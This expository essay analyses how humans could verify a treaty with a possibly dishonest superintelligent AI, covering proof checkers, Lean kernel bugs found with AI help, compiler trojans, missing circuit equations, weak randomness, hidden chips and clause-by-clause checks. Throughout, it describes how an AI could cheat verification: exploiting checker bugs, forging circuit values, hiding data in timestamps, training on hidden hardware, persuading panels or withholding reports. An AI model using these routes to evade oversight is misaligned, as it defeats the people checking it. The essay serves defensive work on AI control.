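Every method so far ends with a program that accepts or rejects, and people act on its answer. An AI that can't prove a false claim may find it easier to interfere with that program. The *trusted base* is everything that has to work correctly for "accepted" to mean that the claim is true. For a formal proof, such as a proof that control software meets its specification, it has five layers:

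| Layer | What it has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Express what the parties meant | It is true for a trivial reason |
| Axioms | Not contradict one another | Someone adds one that is false |
| Checking program | Reject every invalid step | It leaves out a check |
| Compiler and runtime | Turn the checker's source code into machine code that does the same thing | The machine code does something else |
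| Operating system and hardware | Run the machine code and show its verdict | Another program changes the verdict |

An interactive proof adds the verifier's random numbers. A succinct certificate adds a hardness assumption and the code that turns a computation into equations.

The axioms are probably the safest layer. Mathematicians have shown that Lean's logic, with its three standard axioms, is free of contradictions as long as ordinary set theory extended with some very large infinite sets is too. Gödel showed that nobody can prove this assumption without making a stronger one. Nobody has found a contradiction in set theory in a century of scrutiny, but a superintelligence that did could prove anything.

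People also have to notice when a proof uses axioms beyond the standard ones. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of code that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. The company had used GPT-5.6 to find a text function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. Lean's *kernel*, the program that checks each step, worked correctly, but the proof used an option that makes Lean rely on the compiler too. Anyone who lists the proof's axioms in Lean will see an extra one.

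### A compiler that hides its own changes

People can read a checker's source code, but the computer runs machine code, which a compiler produces. In his Turing Award lecture of 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how a compiler can sabotage a program whose source code is flawless:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises the program that checks passwords and adds a second, secret password to its machine code.
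2. The attacker adds another change. When the compiler recognises its own source code, it puts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and restores the original source code.

From then on, the source code of both programs is clean, but whenever anyone recompiles the compiler, the installed version puts both changes back. An attacker who targeted a proof checker could make it accept any proof containing a certain long number, which ordinary tests would never include. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His attack assumes that people build each new compiler with the previous one, and that the hidden code still recognises its targets after programmers revise them.

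David Wheeler published a defence in 2005, *diverse double-compiling*, which requires a second compiler from a different source. The parties start with the suspect compiler and its source code:

1. They compile the source code with the second compiler. The result, X, does what the source code says, although its machine code looks different because the second compiler chooses different instructions.
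2. They compile the same source code with X, which gives Y.
3. They compile it with the suspect compiler, which gives Z, and compare Y with Z bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler adds no hidden changes, it and X are translations of the same source code, so they produce identical output. If it adds hidden changes when it compiles its own source code, those changes appear in Z but not in Y. Wheeler tried the method on GCC, a large, widely used compiler, and on a small compiler with a hidden change planted on purpose, which the comparison exposed.

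The main assumption is that the second compiler doesn't contain the same trap. It can be slow and have other bugs, as long as they don't affect this source code. A compiler from an archive that predates the AI would be a good choice. Compiling must also give the same result every time, so the output can't include the date, for example. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source code and check that it's harmless.

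### Checking each result

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking a program's individual answers instead of the program. Their checker treats the program as a prover and may run it on further inputs. It accepts if the program is always right, and almost certainly rejects if the answer being checked is wrong. Not counting the time spent running the program, the checker must be much faster than the program, so it can't simply be a second program that solves the same problem.

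Suppose a program decides whether graphs A and B are isomorphic. If it answers "no", the checker runs the graph protocol with the secret coin. If it answers "yes", the checker uses the program to find a relabelling. The checker marks one point of A, marks each point of B in turn, and asks the program each time whether the marked graphs still match. When they do, the checker keeps that pair marked and moves on to the next point of A. For 20 points this takes at most 210 questions, and the checker can then test the relabelling directly.

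An older check by Rūsiņš Freivalds is useful for neural networks, whose computation is mostly matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 10^12 multiplications by the ordinary method. To check the product, the verifier multiplies it by a random list of zeros and ones, then multiplies the same list by the two original matrices, one after the other. If the product is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Each test takes about 3 × 10^8 steps, so 40 tests take little more than 1 percent of the original work and miss an error less than once in a trillion times.

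With a checker, the parties don't have to trust the chip that multiplied the matrices, but they do have to trust the much smaller checker and its random coin flips. Many tasks may have no such checker. Nobody knows whether the hardest problems in NP have one, because a program that can only answer those problems may be too weak to prove its "no" answers.

### Bugs that AI found in proof assistants

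Proof assistants limit how much people have to trust by separating the search for a proof from the checking of it. However clever or faulty the search program is, it has to write out the proof in elementary steps for the kernel, the program that checks them. A bug in the search program therefore can't make a false theorem pass, but a bug in the kernel can. Once a kernel accepts a proof of one false statement, it will accept a proof of any statement.

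In March 2026 a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of a false statement in Rocq, a long-established proof assistant formerly named Coq, and none in Lean's official kernel. By summer, newer models had helped people find bugs in Lean's kernel too. Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July. An attacker could use the bug only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. It didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

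Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had made with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The false proof passed Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, explained in a postmortem that two unrelated bugs were responsible. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian-links, gives long extracts from it. Comparator did not protect against the problem this time, according to Lean's notice of 28 July.

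The current version of nanoda was safe because its developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both discoveries came at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to make them.

Lean's release notes of 10 August list five soundness bugs in the kernel, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five also affected comparator. All or most of these bugs were presumably already there in March, so the clean result then was evidence about Opus 4.6 and its user more than about the kernel. Lean isn't unusual in having such bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz affair, notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had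 them too.

Mathematically verified code has done well in comparison. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an experiment in which a Claude agent attacked a compression program that other AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The agent ran the program on more than 105 million test inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It found two faults elsewhere, in places where an attacker would have looked anyway. One was a memory error in Lean's *runtime*, the support code that every compiled Lean program relies on, and the other was in a part that nobody had verified.

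### Whether independent checkers fail independently

Suppose each of three checkers misses one mistake in a thousand. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same mistake only once in a billion. This calculation works for accidental mistakes, such as a misplaced symbol. But a dishonest prover looks for a proof that all three accept, and Kumar's false proof shows that a single file can get past two different checkers. The effort needed to find the bugs adds up instead of multiplying, so if each bug takes a month to find, all three take three months.

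Checkers can also share mistakes. In the Collatz case, a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design. Writing checkers in different programming languages doesn't prevent this. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 entries in late November 2026, some of them variants of the same program. Nine accepted at least one of its 97 invalid proofs, and six of those nine, written in five different languages, accepted the same invalid proof.

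The Arena's tests consist of known errors, and programmers can correct a checker until it passes. The official kernel now rejects all 97 invalid proofs. This shows that its developers have fixed the known bugs, but not how many others a superintelligence would find.

A more promising approach is to prove that the checker is correct. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro describes a checker for Lean that is written in Lean, so that he can prove theorems about it. The work exposed a soundness bug, which the developers fixed. But Carneiro had proved only parts of the kernel correct, and lean4lean was still vulnerable to the Collatz trick.

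Humans have one advantage over a dishonest prover, because a proof is a fixed file and they can write new checkers after receiving it. The prover can't look for bugs in a program that doesn't exist yet, so it can only guess which mistakes programmers tend to make. The Arena suggests such guesses would sometimes be right. New checkers appear quickly, and Breitner (2026), in an update on the Arena, counted five separate ones in February. Before an irreversible step, the parties could therefore publish the proof, wait several months, and offer rewards for new checkers and for bugs in the existing ones.

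### Missing equations in succinct proofs

Succinct certificates have another weak point in the *circuit*, the set of equations that represents the computation. If programmers leave out an equation, a prover can satisfy all the others with false values.

In the zero-knowledge version of the training clause, the AI writes the difference between 10^24 and the size of each run as 80 binary digits. For each digit b, the circuit needs the equation b(b − 1) = 0, which holds only if b is 0 or 1. If a programmer forgot this equation, the AI could hide a run over the limit. It would enter the whole difference, a negative number that becomes enormous modulo the prime, as the last "digit" and put zeros everywhere else. Every remaining equation would hold. Neither honest users nor tests with honest data would reveal the mistake, because the circuit would still accept all true claims.

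In 2024 Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues surveyed 141 vulnerabilities that auditors and others had reported in systems for succinct arguments. Missing equations accounted for about 96 percent of those in circuits. Many developers have since moved to *zero-knowledge virtual machines*, which use one general circuit for an entire processor so that programmers can write ordinary programs instead of equations. In 2025 Christoph Hochrainer and colleagues tested six such machines automatically and found eleven bugs in three of them, including one that earlier audits had missed. Even when the circuit is sound, a flaw in the program that runs inside the machine can let someone forge a proof. Trail of Bits exploited such a program to forge a version of Google's quantum proof.

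These figures are weak evidence of how many bugs remain, because they also depend on how hard people looked. FlashProve and Sable are so new that outsiders have had little time to attack them.

Developers can also prove that a circuit contains all the equations it needs. Reservoir, the package index for Lean, lists a project that does this for one of these virtual machines, SP1. The project proves soundness and completeness separately for each part of the circuit, such as addition, division and memory access. People then have to trust Lean's kernel and the formal description of the processor instead of the programmers who wrote the equations.

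### Checking a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The largest test of these methods so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It says that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line.

The situation resembled a weak verifier facing a strong prover. The proof fills 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), and came with a four-page note. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also acknowledged that he had not mastered all the mathematics involved.

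The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, issued a joint statement declaring their full confidence in the proof (reprinted in full in IT之家, 2026). They applied four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, had published on 12 November, eight days before the proof became public.

1. *The statement is correct.* Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had presented more than a year earlier. Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it.
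2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled the library without errors, and all of them obtained the same *export*, a file that lists the elementary steps of the proof.
3. *The code proves that statement.* A library could define something weaker and give it the same name. The community therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical to it.
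4. *The proof is valid.* Several programs checked the export, including Lean's official kernel and checkers by other people in other languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is consistent.

The third criterion guards against the kind of mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations and its Lean code. In this case there was no paper to compare with the code, and the formal statement existed before the proof.

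Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. Nanoda accepted the export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, although five passed only after he raised a limit on the number of steps. The five main theorems use nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also tested whether the result implies other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to detect a faulty definition.

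*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November, Sutherland's log still listed the official kernel's check of the complete export as running, although the previous day's joint statement described it as complete. Someone else may have finished the check first. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, also still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

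The number of checkers overstates how much independent evidence there is. Con-leche and con-ron gave matching answers on all 30 of the Arena's borderline tests, which have no agreed answer. In one case, only they and two related programs accepted the proof. They probably share a design, so they count for less than two independent checkers would. Their soundness proofs are better evidence than their number, but the proofs don't cover everything, because con-leche is written in Lean and so relies on Lean's compiler and runtime. Con-ron is written in Rust, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime would be unlikely to affect both.

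The export was essential because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code in Lean or in a library can spoil the verification or destroy files. An export contains nothing to run, so using one protected the verdict, but the people who compiled the library to obtain it still put their computers at risk. If the prover is untrusted, the verifier shouldn't compile the prover's code. The prover can send an export instead, and the verifier can check it and compare its theorem with the agreed statement.

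The proof is very probably correct, but the timing was fortunate. In July, the official kernel would have accepted a false proof from anyone who knew about the Collatz bug. Completing the checks in a day also took dozens of volunteers. When Anthropic published its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool himself. Parties to an agreement would need a permanent staff for this work, and most of the agreement's terms would have no statement that experts had already agreed on.

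### Random numbers that the prover cannot predict

Checking a formal proof requires no randomness, but the sum-check protocol and live questions about a hash tree give the verifier no assurance if the prover can predict the verifier's random numbers. Computers usually collect a small amount of physical noise and use a program to stretch it into a long sequence of numbers, and both steps have failed in practice.

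In 2006 a change to Debian, a popular version of Linux, left its random number generator with only 32,768 possible starting points, and nobody noticed for almost two years. If the verifier in the graph protocol used such a generator, a lying prover could guess the starting point and, if the guess was right, predict every coin toss. The prover would succeed at least once in 32,768 attempts on average, whether the protocol had 20 rounds or 2,000.

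A fault can also be deliberate. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants in Dual EC, an American standard for generating random numbers, could have kept a secret that makes its output predictable. Statistical tests don't detect this, because the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the secret.

For important checks, people could use dice to generate the verifier's random challenges. Sum-check with 60 variables and the prime 2^61 − 1 needs 60 challenges of 61 bits, or 3,660 bits. A die gives about 2.6 bits per throw, so roughly 1,400 throws are enough.

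The parties can also add numbers from several sources modulo the prime. If everyone first commits to their number, the sum is unpredictable as long as at least one source is. However, the members who open their commitments last can see what the result will be and refuse to open. If the committee then carries on without them, ten colluding members can choose among up to 2^10 results, which raises a soundness error of 2^-40 to as much as 2^-30. To prevent this, each member can give the others shares of their number in advance, so that a majority can reconstruct it.

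A verifier can use quantum physics to test a random number generator that someone else built. In the game described earlier, separated players who have fixed their answers in advance win at most 75 percent of the rounds. If two separated devices win clearly more often, their answers can't all have been fixed beforehand, so they contain new randomness even if the devices' maker is dishonest. In 2018 Peter Bierhorst and colleagues used a related experiment to produce 1,024 certified random bits. The verifier still needs some trusted randomness to choose the questions and must keep the devices from sending their results to the prover.

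### Preparing the tools before signing

These failures are all easier to avoid if humans choose their tools before the AI can influence them. They could archive the source code of several checkers, along with old compilers, and publish the hashes widely. Small checkers are best, since people can read them line by line. Checkers for Metamath, a formal language with very few built-in rules, fit into a few hundred lines. A checker that does less for the prover needs longer proofs, but a powerful AI can easily write them.

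Archived tools also contain undiscovered bugs, and the AI might influence the later versions that fix them. In the Collatz case, the older version of nanoda accepted the false proof and the newer one rejected it. The parties can avoid choosing between versions by accepting a proof only if every checker, old and new, accepts it. Adding a checker then can't cause a false proof to pass, even if the AI has sabotaged that checker, because the others can still reject the proof.

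A single faulty checker can block correct proofs. The parties could require a checker to report which step it rejected, and people could then examine that step by hand.

The same rule applies to hardware. The parties can run the checkers on processors from different manufacturers and countries, including some made before the AI existed. Even on a computer a thousand times slower than Sutherland's, nanoda would finish checking the Riemann Hypothesis in about 19 days, if the computer had enough memory. The computers shouldn't be connected to any network, and each needs to show only one bit, "accept" or "reject".

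The verifier's computers should treat whatever the AI sends as data and never run it. A near-disaster in 2024 shows how easily this rule fails. A contributor to xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust and then hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. The scripts that built the program unpacked the hidden code and added it to the program. Andres Freund, an engineer, discovered the backdoor because logging in to his test machines took half a second longer than usual. Data can also exploit a bug in the program that reads it, as the error in Lean's runtime shows. The format should therefore be very simple, and the trusted base should include the code that reads it as well as the checker.

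### If AI wrote the tools

By the time anyone signs such an agreement, AI may have written most of the available software, including the checkers. Checkers written by different companies' AI systems may still share mistakes, because the systems learned from much the same code. A tool's description of itself isn't enough reason to trust it, either. Lean Kernel Arena includes a checker written in Vow, a programming language designed for AI agents. The Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the checker as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepted two of the Arena's invalid proofs.

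An AI-written checker is much easier to trust if it comes with a soundness proof that an older, human-written checker accepts. The parties can then use the new checker for its speed, while trusting only the old checker, the statement of soundness, and the equipment that runs both checkers. The old checker can be slow because it only has to check the soundness proof once. However, if the AI knows about a bug in the old checker, it can use that bug to certify a sabotaged replacement, making every later check unreliable.

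In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a version of Linux, showed how to build their system from source code starting with a program of only 357 bytes, short enough for a person to read and work out what each byte does. The program builds a slightly more capable one, which builds another, and so on until there is a modern compiler. People still have to read the source code at each stage, and the process runs on an existing operating system and processor, which could interfere with it.

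Reading source code is also less reliable than it sounds. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write short programs that looked innocent but did something harmful, and the harmful behavior in the best entries was very hard to spot. A superintelligence would presumably be better at this. Humans should therefore write the smallest checker themselves, even if an AI could write a faster one.

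People could check a few claims without a computer. When every variable has degree 1, the sum-check verifier does one multiplication of two 19-digit numbers and some additions per round. If each multiplication takes half an hour with pencil and paper, 60 rounds take 30 hours, and several people can repeat the work to catch slips. They have to trust only the dice, their arithmetic, and the original formula. That formula must be short because they also have to evaluate it by hand at the end, so this wouldn't work for a training log with millions of entries.

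## A specimen agreement checked clause by clause

Drafters can write four of the specimen agreement's seven clauses as predicates, though each predicate covers less than the clause's original wording. For the other three clauses, on inventory, influence and duration, the table gives the nearest available check.

| Clause | Predicate | Proof system | Inputs to trust | Renewal | What a cheat could still do |
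|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Program P meets specification S on every input | Formal proof, which several checkers read in full | The specification; the hardware; that P is the program installed | Each new version | Use whatever S leaves out |
| Identity | The registered whole-number model gave this reply to this full prompt | Hash-based proof of inference with live questions | The registered hash; the log of prompts and replies | 25 random replies a day | Slip a single reply past the sample; register a model with a backdoor |
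| Training | Every model in service used at most 10^24 operations over its whole history | Re-running in a data centre under human control | The starting weights; the origin of the data | Before a model enters service | Train on hidden hardware and use the model in secret |
| Inventory | None | None for the clause; a hash tree fixes the declared list | Chip counts, satellite images, inspectors | Daily list, random visits | Run a site that nobody has found |
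| Territory | The images show no new structure more than ten metres across | None needed | The satellites and the image software | Weekly | Build underground, or build something small |
| Influence | None | A human panel, with a rival AI as critic | The message log; the critic; the panel's judgement | Continuous | Persuade the panel |
| Duration | None for the future; for the past, every report so far passed | One running certificate for the whole log | The log; the hash function | Daily, with a monthly archive copy | Break the terms after the latest report |

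For the training clause, re-running takes far less computation than a full proof. The territory clause needs no proof from the AI because humans take the pictures and can run the program themselves. Inspectors can also visit the reserved areas. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspection is possible today but takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

 

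### Hidden hardware and the size of the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the control of AI hardware into three tasks: keeping known chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to need less computation. A site with 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. In a test they cite, a program searching satellite images found every data centre that drew more than that and missed every one that drew less. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

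Those estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Public sources identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, and about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work.

How much this matters depends on the number in the training clause. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit on total training computation, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a hidden site would reach those limits in:

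| Hidden chips | 10^24 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 790 years |

With the higher limit, inspectors could ignore the containers and concentrate on large sites. But the AI could then openly train models with a thousand times as much computation.

Harack and colleagues ask how concerned a verifier should be if a perfect system covers 80 percent of the other side's hardware, and answer that it depends on the political reasons for the agreement. Under the specimen agreement, the verifier should be very concerned, because if the remaining 20 percent of the world's AI chips matched the H100 and could work together, they would finish a run at the agreement's limit in about ten minutes.

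### Replacing "manipulate" with a logged channel

Harack and colleagues leave out agreements that are solely about beliefs or intentions, because nobody can observe either. If "manipulate" means "influence with bad intent", the influence clause has the same problem. The parties could replace it with "The AI sends messages only through a logged channel", which has a predicate:

for every message m that leaves a declared site: H(m) is in the log

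*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to obtain the inputs. The verifier captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the operator later shows that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The method does not cover undeclared computers, which can send messages that no log contains, so the new influence clause is only as reliable as the inventory clause.

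The new wording also no longer serves the original purpose. An AI could log every message while manipulating millions of people, and a panel would still have to recognise the manipulation. Harack and colleagues warn that inspectors who see all of a data centre's traffic may not understand all of it, since a sender could hide information in the last digits of timestamps or decimal numbers. The AI could also influence people without sending them anything, for instance by setting prices.

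People would also lose some privacy, because the log would contain whatever the AI told them about their health or money. If the verifier stores only hashes and leaves the text with the AI, the AI can refuse to produce a message when the panel asks for it.

A stricter rule could forbid the AI to write to anyone who has not written to it first. A program can check this by looking for an earlier incoming message from the same person. The rule would stop unsolicited campaigns but also stop the AI from warning a town about a flood. Before adopting any such rule, the parties could pay outsiders to find ways to manipulate people without breaking it.

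### A limit that has to last fifty years

The duration clause also needs new wording, such as "No AI runs on declared hardware without a proof less than a day old." Humans can check this every day, but the clause no longer provides any assurance about what the AI will do tomorrow or about successors on other hardware.

The agreement's terms also become outdated as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a result that takes 10^24 operations at signing would take about 4 × 10^21 five years later, which the container with 100 chips could perform in just over a day. Over fifty years, the same rate would reduce the run to one or two operations. That outcome is absurd, but a fixed limit would not stay meaningful for the whole period at any plausible rate.

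The parties therefore need a procedure for changing the limit, and an AI that can persuade the people in charge of that procedure can get the limit raised without breaking the agreement. One protection is a schedule that lowers the limit every year unless humans vote to keep it, so that the default is the more cautious option. But each reduction makes smaller hidden sites dangerous, and smaller sites are harder to find.

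### The error budget

Suppose the verifier checks 25 replies a day for the identity clause. Daily reports on inventory and duration, together with proofs for new software and training runs, bring the total to about 10,000 certificates a year, or 500,000 in fifty years. If each has a soundness error of 2^-40, the chance that luck ever gets a false one accepted is at most

500,000 × 2^-40 ≈ 4.5 × 10^-7

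or about 5 in 10 million. This bound holds even if every claim is false and the AI plans all its attempts together. It assumes live questions and one attempt per certificate, so any retries after a rejection count towards the total.

Nobody knows the other risks as precisely. For illustration, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the AI can falsify an important input without detection, a 1 percent chance that it finds a serious bug in the checker before humans do, and a 10 percent chance that a predicate has a dangerous loophole. If these are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 15 percent. Improving the soundness error from 2^-40 to 2^-80 would lower that chance by less than one in two million. Halving the risk of a false input would lower it by 2.2 percentage points, about 50,000 times as much.

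At 10,000 attempts a year, an AI relying on luck would need about 110 million years on average to pass once. Finding a bug is far easier, and a single bug can let through every false certificate that follows. *Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2026) reports a $70,000 reward for one such bug in Noir, a language for writing zero-knowledge proofs. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, had earlier found a bug in another system, and that bug earned $50,000.

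The first two known attacks on zero-knowledge circuits in live use needed even less skill. According to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, the developers had skipped the last step of a trusted setup, so anyone could forge proofs from public values. Friendly hackers removed about $1.5 million from one system to protect it, and an attacker emptied the other.

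Verifiers should therefore test their tools with false claims as well as true ones. Watzinger and colleagues run a program on two inputs that give different outputs, then combine the first input with the second output. They also mix the intermediate values from both runs so that as many equations as possible still hold. A sound system must reject this false record. Their tests found 13 bugs in four sets of tools, and seven of the bugs affected soundness. Tests that used only honest runs, with the same budget, missed all the soundness failures that the false records had exposed. The parties could test the training clause the same way, by combining a log that exceeds the limit with the verdict from one that does not.

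Most of the money should go to the inputs, since inspectors, meters and chip counts cost far more than proofs. Predicates need less money but more attention from people who are good at finding loopholes. For the design clause, which has few physical inputs, most of the effort should go to the specification and the checkers. A smaller soundness error is still worth having because it takes little extra work. The graph protocol, for example, would need 80 rounds instead of 40.

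### When no proof arrives

Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips has to send a proof every hour, and one doesn't arrive. The agreement could count this as a breach or as no evidence either way.

If a missing proof is a breach, humans will sometimes punish an AI that has kept the terms, because meters break and bugs in proof software can block valid proofs. If 0.1 percent of hourly proofs fail for innocent reasons, an honest AI will be in breach about nine times a year at each site. Anyone who wants to end the agreement could also cause a breach by cutting a cable.

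A party may also stay silent to protect a different secret. Harack and colleagues mention that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus. Many governments suspected he was hiding weapons, but after the 2003 invasion, American-led inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

If a missing proof has no consequences, the AI can stop reporting whenever it wants to cheat. The 100,000 chips need seven hours for a run at the limit, so the AI would have to miss only seven of the year's 8,760 hourly reports. That is 0.08 percent, less than the rate of innocent failures.

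A better rule makes reporting a duty separate from the clause that the report concerns. The START arms control treaty did this by requiring each side to broadcast the data from its missile tests without encryption. Under such a rule, an AI that withheld a report would have broken the reporting duty, and nobody would have to claim that it had trained a forbidden model. Harack and colleagues also suggest limits on the number and complexity of declarations, which would stop the AI from hiding a gap by flooding the verifier with paperwork.

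The response to a gap should depend on what the chips could have done during it. If the parties tolerate gaps long enough for a tenth of a forbidden run, a site with 100,000 chips may be silent for 42 minutes in total, and a site with 1,000 chips for about three days. After that, humans cut the power until inspectors have accounted for the missing time, for example by re-running the declared work and comparing it with the hashed traffic. Gaps that have been accounted for no longer count towards the total. The shutdown takes some computing time from an honest AI and forces a dishonest one to get past an inspection. Hospitals and other essential services would need backup systems that don't depend on the same servers.

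This rule is fair only if an honest AI can supply the proof. The parties should therefore test each proof system at full scale before signing. The AI cannot prove that it has no hidden hardware, however much computing power it has, so a rule that treated a missing proof as a breach would put it in violation on the first day. For inventory, influence and duration, the agreement should instead list the records that the AI must supply, such as the chip register and the message log, and apply the reporting duty to those records.
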